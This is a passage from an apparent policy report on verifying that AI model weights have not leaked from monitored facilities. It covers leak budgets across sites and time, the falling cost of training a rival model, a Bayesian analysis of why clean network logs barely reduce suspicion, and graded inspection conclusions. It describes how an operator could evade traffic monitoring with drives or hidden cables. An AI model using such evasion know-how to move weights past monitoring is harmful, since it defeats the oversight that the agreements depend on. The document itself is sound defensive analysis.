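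Even if the inspector knows every site, separate findings for each can be misleading. Suppose ten facilities hold the model and each can show, with good controls, that at most 103 GB leaked. Together they could have leaked 1,030 GB, enough for five compressed copies. Rinberg and colleagues give a more extreme example of 10,000 servers each leaking a ten-thousandth of the weights. To rule out a 188 GB copy, the ten facilities would have to share one limit, with each keeping its possible leak below 19 GB in 180 days, or 9.6 kbit/s.

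The same reasoning applies to consecutive periods at one site. If 103 GB could have leaked in the first half of the year and another 103 GB in the second, the inspector can no longer rule out a compressed copy for the whole year, even though the inspector could rule one out for each half separately. At this rate, even the good controls support the claim for only about 11 months.

### When a slow leak stops mattering

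By then, a competitor may be able to build an equally capable model for much less money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates from 2024 that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year, and that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing. Together these make training 3.9 times cheaper per year. If the original model cost $200 million to train, matching it would cost

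| Time since training | Cost of an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| 11 months | $59 million |
| 2 years | $13 million |
| 3 years | $3 million |

A copy completed after 11 months would therefore still save the recipient a lot of money. If the operator halved the possible leak rate, the copy would take 22 months and save about $17 million. These figures are rough, and progress could speed up once AI does more of the research, according to the same source. They also apply only to a recipient with the skill and chips to train a model. A stolen copy keeps its value much longer for a recipient without them.

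Freely available models reduce that value further, because a stolen copy adds little once anyone can download a model that does the same things. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say that China's adoption of open-weight models is closing the gap with the United States.

Whether an inspector may use this argument depends on the agreement's purpose. If the agreement is meant to preserve a lead, the obligation can lapse when the model falls behind. If the model can help people make biological weapons, it will still be able to in three years, when newer models are better at everything. A slow leak of such a model matters until the same ability is available elsewhere, and the budget has to last until then.

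### How much a clean log should change an inspector's mind

A thief who broke in over the internet may be unable to carry a drive out of the building. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider with a USB drive from their calculations. A dishonest operator has plenty of insiders, so it would probably copy the weights to a drive. The network log would then show no suspicious transfer whether or not the operator had cheated.

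Bayes' rule shows how much a clean log should count. All of the numbers in this example are assumptions:

- Before seeing the log, the inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the operator sent a copy away.
- A cheating operator would use a drive 90 percent of the time and the declared link 10 percent of the time.
- If the copy went over the link, the log has a 90 percent chance of revealing it.
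- If nothing went over the link, the log is clean 95 percent of the time. The other 5 percent are harmless faults that look suspicious.

An honest operator produces a clean log with a probability of 0.95. For a cheating one, the probability is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865

The chance that the operator cheated, given a clean log, is then

(0.2 × 0.865) ÷ (0.2 × 0.865 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 18.5 percent

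The inspector's suspicion should therefore drop only from 20 to 18.5 percent. A log that caught every transfer over the link would lower it to 18.4 percent, so improving the log would barely help. More clean logs wouldn't help much either, because an operator that uses drives produces a clean log every time.

Suppose the inspector also searches for drives at the exits, and these searches catch 80 percent of them and never raise a false alarm. If the searches find nothing and the log is clean, the chance of cheating falls to about 4.5 percent. The operator might then switch to a method that neither covers, such as a hidden cable, and the inspector would have to change the assumptions again.

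A suspicious log would be more informative than a clean one. With the original numbers and no exit searches, it would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 20 to 40 percent. Most suspicious logs would still come from honest operators with faulty equipment.

The log is still useful, because without it a cheating operator could send the weights out over the network, which needs no courier and leaves fewer witnesses. Its main benefit is pushing the operator towards methods that guards, cameras and colleagues might detect. Redwood Research likewise regards it as a big win if bandwidth limits force attackers to use physical theft. The inspector gets that benefit only if somebody is watching for physical theft.

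### Grading the conclusion

Nuclear inspectors reach different kinds of findings for different countries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that AI agreements may pose similar problems, including how to verify a nationwide inventory of items with both civilian and military uses. In 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had accepted an additional protocol that gives it more information and access to more places. For 75 of those 137, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, as Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Sometimes the IAEA reaches no conclusion, as the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) noted with concern in a statement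 to the agency's board about the 2025 findings on previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist, which includes searching for hidden data centres. Traffic logs help mainly with declared links. To find hidden copies, inspectors depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective any of the three are.

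Even the strongest evidence that no full copy left wouldn't show that the model's abilities had stayed inside. Competitors can train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. American security agencies warned in September that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Brown and colleagues note, however, that models made this way usually perform much worse than the original. An intruder could also use the model without removing it from the facility.

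The table below lists statements about copies from weakest to strongest, except for the one about large-scale use, which concerns what people do with a copy. Each statement requires most of the evidence needed for the rows above it, plus some of its own. The last column applies the statements to the 180-day case with good controls.

| Statement | What it requires | Verdict in the 180-day case |
|---|---|---|
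| No bulk transfer took place over the declared links | A trusted counter on every declared link, with a total below 3 TB | Justified, since only 1.8 TB left |
| No usable copy left over the declared links | An agreed minimum size for a usable copy, a comparison of bytes with logged answers, and re-runs of a random sample | Justified for copies of 188 GB or more, if the operator can't choose the prompts |
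| No copy left this facility during the 180 days | Searches for hidden cables, shielding, a complete drive ledger and exit searches | Likely, but dependent on how good the searches were |
| No copy has ever left this facility | Monitoring since training began, including that of any older model it came from, and one running total | Justified only if the counter was there from the start, and then no more firmly than the row above |
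| No copy has left any of the operator's facilities | A complete list of sites that have held the weights, and one budget for all of them | Not justified by one facility's records |
| Nobody is running the model on a large scale elsewhere | Tracking of AI chips from the factory onwards, intelligence work and interviews | Not justified by traffic records, which say nothing about use elsewhere |
| No copy exists elsewhere | Knowledge of every drive on which somebody could have stored one | Impossible to prove; insiders and intelligence can only make it more or less likely |
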